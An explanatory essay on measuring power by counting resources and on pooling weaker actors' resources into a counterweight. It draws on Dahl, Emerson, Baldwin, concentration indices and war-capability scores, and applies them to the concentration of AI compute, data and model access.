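# Measuring Power by Resources, and Whether Alliances Can Offset It, in the Age of AI

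## What is power, and why measure it by counting resources?

In the social sciences, power usually means the ability of one actor to get another to do something it would not otherwise do. The actors may be people, companies, governments or alliances of any of these. Scholars and military planners have long tried to measure power, most commonly by counting the things it depends on, such as soldiers, money, votes or legal rights, which they call power resources. Another old idea is that weak actors can resist a stronger one by combining their resources.

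Both ideas now apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Building the most capable AI models takes enormous amounts of computing capacity and data. Few organisations have enough of either, and most other people use the results on terms that those organisations set. Whether counting chips is a good way to judge who has power, and whether the others could offset the leaders by pooling their resources, depends first on how one defines power.

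### Weber's and Dahl's definitions

Most later definitions of power start from the one by the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out its own will "despite resistance", whatever the basis of that probability. Because power is a probability, a powerful actor can still lose occasionally. Weber deliberately left the basis open because any personal quality or combination of circumstances might put someone in a position to impose their will, so no list of power resources is complete.

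Weber distinguished power from authority, which exists when people obey a command because it is a command. A monopolist that can dictate terms to its customers has power over them but no authority. Weber's example is a big bank that forces other banks into a cartel. It has only power over them until its managers start supervising them and expecting them to obey orders regardless of content. Similarly, a cloud-computing company that raises its prices exercises power over its customers, while a government that forbids a chip-maker to export exercises authority as well.

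The American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Most textbooks now define power this way. By this definition, a policeman has power over drivers when he makes them turn left at a junction where they would normally go straight, but someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has none, because they were already doing so.

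Dahl then turned the definition into arithmetic. Take the probability that B does some act x when A intervenes, and subtract the probability that B does x when A does not. The difference, which he labelled M for the German *Macht*, is the amount of A's power over B in that respect:

M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

If the Senate votes for a tax rise with probability 0.4 after the president appeals for one on television, and with probability 0.1 if he makes no appeal, then M is 0.3. If a teacher threatens to fail a student unless he reads a certain book, and the threat raises the probability that he reads it from 0.01 to 0.99, M is 0.98. An M of zero means no power. M is negative when a request makes the requested act less likely, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the son goes swimming because he was asked.

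M measures power for one pair of actors and one kind of response, so it can't by itself show who has more power across different cases. Dahl compared a lecturer who can get ten students to take a Friday examination with a police department that can stop about half the illegal parking near Dahl's office. He thought no one could say which had more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable. In *Power and International Relations*, David Baldwin therefore asks anyone making a claim about power to specify its scope (which part of B's behaviour A can affect) and its domain (which other actors A can affect, and how many). Japan, for example, may have more influence on economic questions than on military ones, and North Korea the reverse.

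### Outcomes, dependence and resources

The most direct way to find out who has power is to look at who wins. Dahl and two colleagues did this for 34 US senators, using roll-call votes from 1946 to 1954. They compared senators in pairs by how much the Senate's chance of passing a bill changed with each one's support or opposition. Eleven senators ranked in the top group on foreign policy and twelve on tax and economic policy, but only three in both. Two unrelated rankings would have shared about four, so influence on one subject did not predict influence on the other.

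Dahl also found a flaw in the method, which he called the problem of the chameleon. Roll-call records show how senators voted and nothing of what they did beforehand. A senator who guesses which side will win, and votes with it, therefore gets a top score without having changed anyone's mind. (Dahl went on to study outcomes again in the city of New Haven, with better records of who had proposed what.)

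Outcomes are also known too late for many purposes. Nicholas Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that knowing who was powerful is less useful than knowing who is powerful now. He warns against confusing power with its successful use, which he calls the exercise fallacy. His example is that few people would call the United States of the 1960s less powerful than North Vietnam, although it failed to get what it wanted there. The example is not clear-cut, because on Dahl's definition the United States did have little power over North Vietnam in the one matter it was fighting about. Its great power lay in other matters and over other countries.

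A different approach starts from the weaker party's needs. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relation, so that "X has power" is an empty statement until one adds over whom. A depends on B more, he wrote, the more A wants something that B controls, and less, the more easily A can get it elsewhere. He counted the cost of going elsewhere as part of the sum. Power is then the other side of dependence:

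P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Emerson left it to experiments to determine exactly how wanting and availability combine, so the equation can rank cases but cannot produce figures by itself. It still distinguishes dependence from wealth. If a town has one lender and many home builders who need loans, and a second lender opens, each builder depends less on the first. The first lender loses power even though it has as much money as before. Thomas Hobbes had made a similar point about a person's worth in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651). He equated worth with the price others would pay for the use of that person's power, so an able general is worth a great deal in wartime and much less in peace.

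Emerson concluded that possessions such as wealth have no place in a general theory of power, because their relevance changes from one relation to the next. Analysts still count them, mainly because they can do so before a conflict happens, whereas outcomes can be observed only afterwards. Measuring dependence requires knowing what each side wants and what it could get elsewhere, which the parties often have good reason to hide. Resources also come in units, and many can be traced through company accounts, customs records and budgets.

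Counting resources is convenient, but it requires inferring power from them. Dahl called the base of power "inert, passive". A president's veto, for example, does nothing until the president uses it or threatens to. He expected studies of resources to remain indispensable, but only because they help us infer how others will respond. Baldwin calls resources the raw materials of power. Whether they are sufficient, or even useful, depends on the goal, just as a good poker hand may be a bad bridge hand. Hobbes counted riches as power only when joined with generosity, because generosity brings friends and servants, while riches without it make their owner a target.

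The number used to measure a resource can also change when the resource itself does not. Kitchen notes that military spending rises when a project overruns its budget, even though the overrun adds nothing to an army's strength. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians revised the basis of their figures, which raised the country's measured GDP by 89 per cent. Formulas that use GDP to measure national power would imply that Nigeria had become nearly twice as powerful, though only the statistics had changed.

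### Compute, data and model access

For AI, analysts mostly look at three resources. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the rated capacity of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. Data are the text, images, code and records of human judgement that models learn from. Model access covers who may use a model, on what terms, and whether they can run or change it themselves.

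*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power much as Weber did, as the ability to secure outcomes one favours even against resistance. It treats unequal access to advanced models and to hardware as routes to power, and reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. It adds a third route, in which an actor combines AI with something it already has. For instance, a government with a large security service may gain more from the same model than a university would.

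Some of these resources are harder to count than others. Compute can be measured as a share of a total, because chips are physical and expensive, and a chip busy with one company's job cannot do another's at the same time. Data are harder to measure this way, because two developers can hold copies of the same text without either having less. A company can, however, have an exclusive right or practical ability to collect certain data. Model access is closer to dependence in Emerson's sense than to a stock. A customer who reaches a model through its developer's online service can lose access when the developer changes the price or the rules, and how much that matters depends on whether another model would do. Users of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, are less exposed, because with enough hardware of their own they can keep running it whatever the developer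 later decides.

### Three measures of concentration

Where shares make sense, a few standard measures each summarise them in a single number. For example, a market might have four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to assess mergers, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Here the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A single firm with the whole market would score 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms would score close to zero.

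The effective number of firms is 10,000 divided by the HHI. Here it is 3.3, which means this market of four firms has the same HHI as a market of 3.3 equal-sized firms.

The Gini coefficient, best known from studies of income, measures inequality among the holders and is zero when all shares are equal. To calculate it, we compare each firm's share with every firm's share, including its own, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean share. Here the sixteen comparisons have an average gap of 12.5 points and the mean share is 25, so the Gini is 12.5 / 50 = 0.25.

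The measures can move in different directions, as a few variations on the same market show.

| Market | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms: 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| Two firms: 50, 50 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0 |
| The four firms, plus 96 with nothing | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.97 |
| The three smaller firms pooled: 60 against 40 | 5,200 | 1.9 | 0.10 |

Two firms with equal shares have a Gini of zero, even though a customer has only those two to choose from. Adding 96 firms with no share raises the Gini almost to its maximum of 1 but leaves the HHI unchanged. The Gini therefore suits a fixed population, such as the countries of the world, while the HHI suits a market where what matters is how many suppliers a buyer effectively has.

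The last row matters most for the idea of a counterweight, meaning an actor or alliance able to refuse, block or outbid a dominant one. When the three smaller firms pool their shares, the HHI rises from 3,000 to 5,200, even though the leader now faces a larger rival. The HHI would also be 5,200 if one dominant firm held 60 per cent and its only competitor held 40. To tell whether an alliance has offset a leader, one has to look at who holds the shares and which side each holder is on.

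### Pooled power

Treating that 60 per cent as a single total also assumes that the three firms act as one. Hobbes wrote that the greatest human power is "compounded of the Powers of most men, united by consent, in one person". In a commonwealth, his word for a state, a single will directs the members' combined power. In a faction, or a league of factions, the use of that power depends on the will of each member. The three firms would resemble a commonwealth if they handed their chips to a common board. If each keeps a veto, the leader can approach them one at a time.

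Emerson drew a related distinction between two ways weaker parties can improve their position. They can find alternatives, as the builders do when a new lender opens, which lowers the stronger party's power. Or they can form a coalition, as workers do when they organise, which raises their own power because the stronger party must now deal with them as a single actor. He added that the weaker party can also escape an unequal relation by no longer wanting what the stronger one controls, or by giving the stronger one something to want in return, such as status.

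Hobbes argued in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by secret plotting or "by confederacy with others, that are in the same danger with himselfe". The shared danger matters because people who do not feel the same threat have less reason to join. The claim is also about killing, which is far easier than building. A group of small countries might be able to deny a leading AI company something it needs and still be unable to train a model as good as the company's.

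Hobbes also noticed that weaker people may join the strong. In the earlier chapter, he wrote that a reputation for power is itself power, because it attracts people who need protection. Similarly, the firm with 10 per cent can join the other small firms or the leader, which would then have half the market.

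## Do scattered resources keep any one group from ruling?

After his work on the Senate, Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, to learn who makes the decisions when nearly every adult may vote but wealth, schooling and connections are very unequal. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 of its taxpayers, held nearly a third of its real property by assessed value. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl concluded that neither they nor any other single group ran the city, although counting property alone would have suggested that they did. The book became the best-known case for pluralism, the view that power in a society is spread among many groups because they hold different resources and compete.

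### Who proposed and who blocked

Some earlier researchers had found the opposite elsewhere. The sociologist Floyd Hunter asked well-informed people in Atlanta whom they thought influential, and in 1953 he described a small circle of business leaders at the top. Dahl wanted evidence of influence at work, since a reputation for power can be undeserved. He and his assistants reconstructed decisions about urban redevelopment, the public schools and the parties' nominations for office. They credited a person with direct influence only if that person had successfully proposed or blocked a policy.

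They compared the people who passed this test with two lists. One held 231 Social Notables, families who had attended the city's debutante ball. The other held 238 Economic Notables, such as bank directors and the heads of companies with large property holdings. Only 24 names were on both lists, according to *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff's critical re-study of the city.

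Different people led in each area. Party leaders chose the candidates for mayor with little help from either set of notables. School officials and the mayor's appointees made most of the eight school decisions that Dahl examined, which ranged from eye tests to the rules for promoting teachers. In redevelopment, notables were 27 times as numerous as chance would predict, but they were only a tenth of the participants. Dahl credited redevelopment mostly to the Democratic mayor, Richard Lee, who took office in 1954, and his aides. Business leaders could often stop a plan that hurt them, but on Dahl's account they seldom started one.

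Ordinary voters had almost no direct influence, but Dahl thought they had a good deal of indirect influence because politicians treated election results as a guide to what the public would accept. He also considered whether the Economic Notables might be settling everything in private. None of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed hinted at such an arrangement, and he found no trace of one in several years of research. He found instead that leaders mostly kept to their own territory before 1953, and that under Mayor Lee they joined a coalition centred on him.

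### Dispersed and cumulative inequalities

Dahl explained this pattern through the city's history. Before 1840 a small Protestant elite had the highest social standing, the best education, the most money and the public offices. He called this cumulative inequality, meaning that whoever leads in one resource leads in nearly all of them. Industrialists then took over the wealth and the offices, but the old families kept their standing and education. Later, politicians from immigrant families won office because voters liked them, although they had little money and less prestige. Office gave them legal authority and city jobs to hand out. Resources in New Haven were still very unequal in the 1950s, but the inequalities had become dispersed, so people with a lot of one resource often had little of another.

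The concentration measures used for markets cannot detect this difference. Suppose four groups divide each of four resources 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, but in a different order each time:

| Group | Money | Votes | Knowledge | Public office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| D | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Every column has a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 3,000. Every column would also score 3,000 in a second city where group A held 40 per cent of each resource, B 30, C 20 and D 10. That city would have one ruling group, whereas the first would have four leaders who need one another. To tell the two cities apart, we have to read along the rows and compare each group's shares across resources.

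The table also leaves out how easily one resource turns into another. If A can buy knowledge, campaign for votes and get its friends into office, its 40 per cent of the money will soon bring it a large share of the other resources. Scattered resources limit A only while such purchases are difficult or other groups can outbid it.

Dahl's other main idea was slack, meaning that most citizens use only a small part of their political resources. They may skip local elections or never write to an official. Skilful politicians can draw on this unused capacity, and leaders have reason to be careful, because people who feel badly hurt can begin to use it. Domhoff describes an example from New Haven fifty years later. In early 2012, neighbourhood candidates backed by a national union became the dominant force on the city's 30-member Board of Aldermen. Yale University then agreed to pay most of the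 cost of a programme that trains residents for jobs at Yale and other local employers. Residents already had the votes, but the union supplied the organisation, which is harder to come by. The wealthy also have slack resources they can use.

### Issues that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that a record of proposals and vetoes omits whatever never became a proposal. They argued that an actor also exercises power by confining public debate to matters that do not threaten it. The New Haven schools show how this could happen. Many notables lived in the suburbs or sent their children to private schools, so they hardly cared about eye tests and teacher promotions, but they did care about the cost of the schools. School spending had to pass a Board of Finance whose members, as Domhoff points out, came overwhelmingly from business. An official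 who wanted a much larger school budget might have quietly dropped the idea, and Dahl's method would not have detected it.

The pluralist reply came from Nelson Polsby, a former student of Dahl's, who argued that countless things do not happen in a city and that researchers have no sound way to choose which of them show power. Matthew Crenson tried to find one in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a clean-air law in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962. This comparison is close to Dahl's own way of calculating power, with East Chicago standing in for Gary without its dominant company. But Gary also had a stronger party machine, so the comparison cannot fully separate the company's effect from the party's. Researchers can therefore study agenda control,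 but they need comparable places, and their results are less certain than a list of votes.

Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that someone can have power over people by shaping what they want, so that they have no grievance to keep off the agenda. Dahl had recognized part of this in *Who Governs?*, where he wrote that leaders shape preferences as well as respond to them. He thought this influence was limited when leaders disagree and compete for support, because citizens then have other sources of information. If the leaders in every area come from one group and agree, citizens hear only one view, and the leaders can combine their resources to persuade or coerce them.

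That answers Lukes only where leaders really disagree. Lukes's view also has a difficulty, because it requires knowing what people would have wanted without the influence, and observers can easily substitute their own opinions. Pluralists prefer to take people's stated wishes as given, which avoids the problem only by assuming that influence did not shape those wishes. The best evidence would again come from comparison, such as comparing what people want before and after they gain a second source of news.

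### What the bank and the university wanted

Domhoff re-examined New Haven using records that Dahl had not used and transcripts of Dahl's interviews. He first challenged Dahl's finding that the social and business elites barely overlapped. To identify the social elite, he used membership of three exclusive clubs instead of the ball. He found that 43 per cent of the people on Dahl's list of Economic Notables belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 24 of the 25 directors of the city's largest bank, the First New Haven National.

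Redevelopment matters more than the other two areas because it was the only one in which business had large sums at stake. In Dahl's account, Mayor Lee coaxed reluctant business leaders into action. But the Chamber of Commerce and planners close to it had been drawing up schemes since the early 1940s, and Yale's officers met the Redevelopment Agency in October 1951, two years before Lee was elected mayor. A week after that election, the chamber's officers decided to ask for a meeting to urge the programme on him. They had lunch with him on 19 November 1953, and he told them he agreed entirely. Later, when Lee's aides took a modest plan for the main shopping street to the First New Haven National Bank, its leaders said they would support only a much bigger one.

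Domhoff also explained why New Haven won so much federal renewal money. By 1972 the city had received $1,018 per resident in grants, compared with $453 in Newark and $409 in Boston. Dahl credited Lee's team, but Domhoff credited Prescott Bush, a Connecticut senator and Yale trustee who sat on the committee that oversaw the grants. Even without New Haven, Connecticut received more per resident than any other state except Alaska, which suggests that a senator's help mattered more than one mayor's skill. Domhoff concluded that the bank and Yale ruled while Lee and his chief aide governed.

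Dahl reviewed the re-study in 1979 and rejected it. The political scientist Douglas Rae, who deplored what redevelopment had done to poor residents, still thought in 2003 that Dahl gave the better account of how it unfolded. Some evidence supports them. Domhoff grants that the minutes don't prove the chamber caused the programme. Business had also wanted redevelopment for a decade without getting it, though Domhoff blames a lack of federal money and slow decisions by the state. A developer with friends in the Democratic Party won the housing site Yale had been counting on. The bank and Lee also depended on each other, since the bank needed his legal authority and votes and he needed its support.

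Domhoff's evidence does refute the claim that business was passive. It also exposes a weakness in Dahl's method, which relied on what participants remembered in 1957 and 1958 about events several years earlier. His main informants on redevelopment were the mayor and the aide who had the most to gain from the story.

### The privileged position of business

Charles Lindblom, who had written with Dahl in the 1950s, raised a problem that archival evidence could not settle. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business is more than one interest group among many. In a market economy, private companies decide where to invest and whom to hire. Governments cannot order them to invest or hire, yet officials lose elections when jobs disappear. Officials therefore have a reason to give companies what they want before any lobbyist asks. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

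Dahl largely accepted the point. In a 1976 preface to their earlier book, he and Lindblom wrote that they had been wrong to treat business as an ordinary group. Other pluralists replied that the privilege varies. David Vogel, for example, pointed to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when US companies lost a series of fights over pollution, safety and consumer protection. An advantage that rises and falls is compatible with pluralism, as long as other groups can sometimes reduce it. The advantage depends heavily on whether a company's threat to leave is believable. A company that can move its investment abroad within a year has more of it than a utility whose pipes can't be moved.

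### 1,779 policy questions

New Haven is only one city, and its records support both readings. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Page compared the theories on national policy. Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, he estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, his stand-in for the economic elite. He also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government made it within four years.

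Gilens scored the balance of groups on a logarithmic scale because a tenth ally adds less than a first. He took the logarithm of one plus the number of groups in favour and subtracted the logarithm of one plus the number against, counting groups with only a mild preference as half. Going from no supporters to one therefore adds 0.69 to the score, while going from ten to eleven adds 0.09.

Taken one at a time, all three influences predicted policy. When Gilens and Page put them in the same regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant, the result for average citizens collapsed:

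| | Alone | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens' support | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens' support | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups' position | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With other groups' views held neutral, a proposed change that one in five affluent people supported had an 18 per cent chance of adoption, and one that four in five supported had a 45 per cent chance. The chance stayed at around 30 per cent regardless of how many average citizens supported the change.

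This weakens the optimistic version of pluralism more than pluralism itself. Gilens and Page distinguished a version in which interest groups together represent everyone from a biased version in which business groups predominate. The combined positions of all interest groups had almost no correlation with average citizens' views (0.04), and those of business groups had a slightly negative correlation (−0.10). Groups do compete, as Dahl claimed, but this evidence suggests that the overall result does not reflect what most people want. Gilens and Page's three influences together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, which is a small share if some groups dominate.

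### How often do the rich and the middle disagree?

Critics soon noticed that the rich and the middle-income group mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that the two groups agreed on more than 90 per cent of the questions and that the rich won 53 per cent of their disagreements. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) counted 185 questions on which the groups disagreed. The middle-income group got its way on 47 per cent of these, or about 87. If a coin toss had decided each question, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40 per cent of the time.

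Bashir also tested the regression on artificial data in which he knew each group's true influence and gave the groups the same high correlation as in the real data. When he set the middle's true coefficient at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still reported essentially zero in over 20 per cent of trials. The figure of 0.03 is therefore not very reliable. The 185 questions are also weak evidence because the dataset contains overlapping questions. At least nine concern the North American trade agreement, and each is counted as a separate win for the affluent.

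Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that winning is not the same as having influence. Average citizens often get what they want because the affluent want it too, which makes them "coincident beneficiaries" of the affluent's power. This is Dahl's chameleon problem with the middle class in the senator's place. The argument applies well to the nine in ten questions on which the groups agree, but much less well to the 185 on which they disagree. Even on those, the middle class may have won as often as it did partly because it more often preferred the status quo, and most proposed changes fail anyway.

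A newer criticism concerns Gilens's earlier work, in which he kept only the policies where two income groups' support differed by more than 10 points. Peter Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this step produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Four invented policies show how:

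| Who is keener | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Affluent | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Low-income | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Low-income | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support from the low-income group has a 10-point higher chance of adoption. When the pairs are combined, the relation reverses. The policy with 30 per cent low-income support has a 40 per cent chance of adoption, while the one with 70 per cent support has a 35 per cent chance. Someone who saw only the combined figures would conclude that officials ignore the poor, or even act against them.

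The affluent still seem to have the advantage, because their preferred pair has the better chance overall. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?*, made a similar point to Enns about the real data. Enns answered that officials can hardly be tracking the gap between two groups' opinions, so something else must explain the difference. Within each pair, the two groups' support also rises together, so one cannot tell from the figures which group officials are following. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot show whether policy responds more to one income group than another, but he finds that policy follows the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups.

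Both sides agree that the data reveal little about the very rich. The 90th percentile meant a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which Enns compares to that of two schoolteachers in California. Gilens and Page defend using this income level as a stand-in for the very rich by citing a 2011 survey, in which the views of the top 2 per cent of earners were much closer to those of the top tenth than to the average. Enns disputes that it can stand in for multimillionaires. The claim that average Americans have no influence has lost most of its support, but these surveys largely do not test whether a few extremely rich people or companies have far more than their share.

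### Dahl's question, put to AI

Dahl began his study of New Haven by asking whether people who had more of one resource also had more of the others. For AI, the resources to compare are compute, data, models, money and political access. Stead and Hobbs's figure for Amazon, Google and Microsoft covers only compute. It does not show whether those companies also have the best models, the most exclusive data or the most access to ministers.

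The objections to Dahl add conditions to the test. The leaders in each column must be independent of one another. A developer with the best model might not act independently if it rents its chips from a cloud company and has sold that company a large stake, even though it counts as a separate leader. Money must also not buy the other resources too easily, or a dispersed pattern will become a cumulative one within a few years. Legal authority is the hardest resource for companies to buy outright, and governments hold it, so the test has to include them. But a government that depends on a few companies for investment is in the position Lindblom described and may leave much of its authority unused.

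## How well do resources predict who prevails?

Scholars of international conflict have counted resources more systematically than scholars of cities or companies have. They can check their counts against two centuries of threats and wars between countries, and in many cases historians know who came out ahead. If total resources can predict who will prevail, they should do so in these conflicts.

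### Six resources in one number

The best-known total comes from the Correlates of War project, whose researchers began assembling data on countries' material strength in the 1960s. The current edition, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. It records six things for each state: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, urban population and total population. From these the researchers calculate the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). For each resource they divide a state's amount by the world total for that year, and then they average the six shares:

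CINC = (spending share + personnel share + iron and steel share + energy share + urban population share + total population share) / 6

Suppose a state has 4 per cent of the world's military spending, 6 per cent of its soldiers, 16 per cent of its steel, 10 per cent of its energy use and 12 per cent of both its urban and its total population. These six shares average 10 per cent, so the state scores 0.10. To compare two opponents, researchers usually divide one side's score by the sum of both scores to get the capability ratio. Against an opponent with a score of 0.05, this state's ratio is 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67.

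*The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, counts about 1,200 Google Scholar results for "CINC score" between 2000 and 2025 and notes that it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use the measure. Its appeal is that no other index covers so many countries over so long a period in the same way. But it gives its six components fixed, equal weights, so one per cent of the world's steel counts for as much as one per cent of the world's military spending, in both 1900 and 2020. It also counts city residents in two of the six components.

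A single wrong figure can also greatly distort the scores. An early version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. Correlates of War reports that fixing this typing error cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Because the scores are shares of a world total, the error also made every other country look slightly weaker than it was.

### Subtracting what people cost

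CINC treats a large population only as an advantage, although a government has to feed, police and protect its people before it can use their labour against anyone else. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argued that analysts should measure net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities. Few detailed accounts of these exist for the nineteenth century, so he approximated net resources by multiplying gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) by GDP per head.

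Since GDP per head is GDP divided by population, the measure equals GDP squared divided by population. If two countries have the same GDP and one has twice as many people, the more populous one scores half as high. Other researchers directly subtract the cost of keeping the population at subsistence from GDP and call the remainder surplus domestic product.

Two invented countries show how far apart these measures can be. The last row assumes that subsistence costs $1,000 a head.

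| | Populous country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 million | 50 million |
| GDP | $2,000 billion | $1,500 billion |
| GDP per head | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| GDP × GDP per head (rich country = 100) | 9 | 100 |
| Surplus domestic product | $1,000 billion | $1,450 billion |

The populous country has the larger GDP, but the rich one leads on both net measures, by about eleven to one on Beckley's and by less than one and a half to one on the other. The margins differ because Beckley's measure is only a proxy. It gives GDP per head the same weight as GDP, which the idea of net resources doesn't require, and a different exponent would give a different margin.

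The measure also gives odd results when countries combine. If these two countries merged, they would have a GDP of $3,500 billion, 1,050 million people and about $3,333 a head. On the scale in the table the union would score 26, about a quarter of what the rich country scores alone. That makes sense if the rich country takes on responsibility for the other's people. In an ordinary alliance, however, each government goes on looking after its own population and lends the other its army, so it is more reasonable to add the two scores, which gives 109. One therefore cannot calculate the strength of an alliance from its members' totals without knowing which costs they have agreed to share.

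### Do the higher scores win?

Beckley tested his measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and it predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross indicators did. The period suits his argument because it includes several defeats of imperial China by much smaller countries with higher output per head, a pattern that GDP alone fails to predict. Still, the comparison is fair in the sense that he tested both kinds of measure on the same cases.

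In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well the capability ratio, the most common measure of power, predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning to find the combination of the same underlying data that best predicted the outcomes. The resulting score, Dispute Outcome Expectations, did better than the ratio by an order of magnitude.

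Ten times a tiny improvement on guessing may still be a modest improvement. The comparison is useful mainly because both scores use the same raw data. The six resources evidently carry information about who will win, and averaging them with equal weights loses most of it. The better score is harder to interpret because it has no short formula. It also estimates only how a military dispute between a particular pair of countries would end, so it is not a suitable way to rank countries by their power in general.

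Another reason to be careful with low rates of success is that disputes are not a random sample of disagreements. A government that expects to lose will often give way before anyone moves a soldier, so no dispute is recorded. In the disputes that are recorded, the weaker side had some reason to think it could hold out, perhaps because it cared more or because the stronger side was busy elsewhere. Resources may therefore matter more in world politics than the record of disputes suggests. Bachrach and Baratz made the same argument about city politics. It is difficult to say how large this effect is in world politics, because that would require counting the disagreements that never became disputes.

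### Resources for what?

In Vietnam, the United States was ahead on all of these measures and still failed. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin gives two ways to explain such cases. One is that the stronger side had the resources it needed but used them badly, through incompetence or lack of will. The other is that the analyst counted the wrong resources, because those that help with one task may not help with another.

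Baldwin preferred the second explanation, mainly because the first can never be proved wrong. However badly an analyst has estimated a country's strength, he can always blame its defeat on its leaders. Baldwin imagined an analyst who cannot understand how a country with so many two-headed goats and so much smog lost the Third World War, and concludes that its leaders lacked commitment. Baldwin did not deny that will matters, but he wanted analysts to estimate it beforehand, along with everything else, so that their predictions could turn out wrong.

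Baldwin's own argument rests on fungibility, which is how easily a resource that works in one setting can serve in another. Money is highly fungible within an economy, since the owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory. No political resource is nearly as fungible. In Baldwin's example, a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't exchange this ability for the leadership of the Third World. Some resources even become liabilities. Baldwin thought a country's nuclear weapons make it harder to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. Adding up a country's resources misses this, because the total treats more of any resource as better.

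Baldwin's main target was a formula by Ray Cline, who had been the CIA's deputy director for intelligence. Cline's *World Power Assessment* (1975) scored forty countries as follows:

perceived power = (population and territory + economy + military) × (strategic purpose + will)

The Soviet Union scored 67.5 and the United States 35. Much of the difference came from the second bracket, which multiplies everything in the first. Cline gave Soviet strategy 0.8 and American strategy 0.3, because he reserved high marks for countries with clear plans for expanding their influence. Suppose two countries both have 50 points of material strength and 0.5 for will. A country with a strategy mark of 0.3 scores 40 and one with 0.8 scores 65, and the entire gap comes from one person's opinion of their plans. The formula also did not specify which governments a country was trying to influence or what it wanted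 from them.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two leading theorists of international relations, shared Baldwin's scepticism about fungibility, but they were willing to start with general assumptions about who is strong and then look for exceptions. Baldwin wanted to start by assuming that each resource works only in its own setting, and to relax that assumption when evidence allowed. His approach takes more work because it requires a separate estimate for each kind of conflict, and a government might imagine thousands. Baldwin replied that most of these conflicts, such as a war between the United States and Canada, are too unlikely to bother with, so a manageable number remains.

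He also granted that some resources are useful in more situations than others, and put money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats near the top. Counting resources can therefore still be useful, because the more widely useful a resource is, the less it matters that the analyst has not specified its purpose. Compute has many uses, since its owner can rent it out for money or run many different models on it, but it is of little help in a dispute decided by legal authority.

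### What a three-to-one advantage is worth

Even when a resource suits the purpose, an advantage rarely guarantees success. Economists describe the relation between the two with a contest success function. If one side puts in an amount a and the other an amount b, the first side's chance of winning is

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly each side's chance of winning responds to a difference in resources. When m is 0, each side has an even chance whatever it puts in. When m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources, as in a raffle with one ticket per unit. When m is very large, the side with more resources wins almost every time, even if its lead is small.

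Take a three-to-one advantage. With m = 0.5, the calculation is √3 / (√3 + 1), which is 1.73 / 2.73, or 63 per cent. With m = 1 it is 3 / 4, or 75 per cent, and with m = 2 it is 9 / 10, or 90 per cent. The same steps for other advantages give this table:

| Advantage | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 to 1 | 63% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

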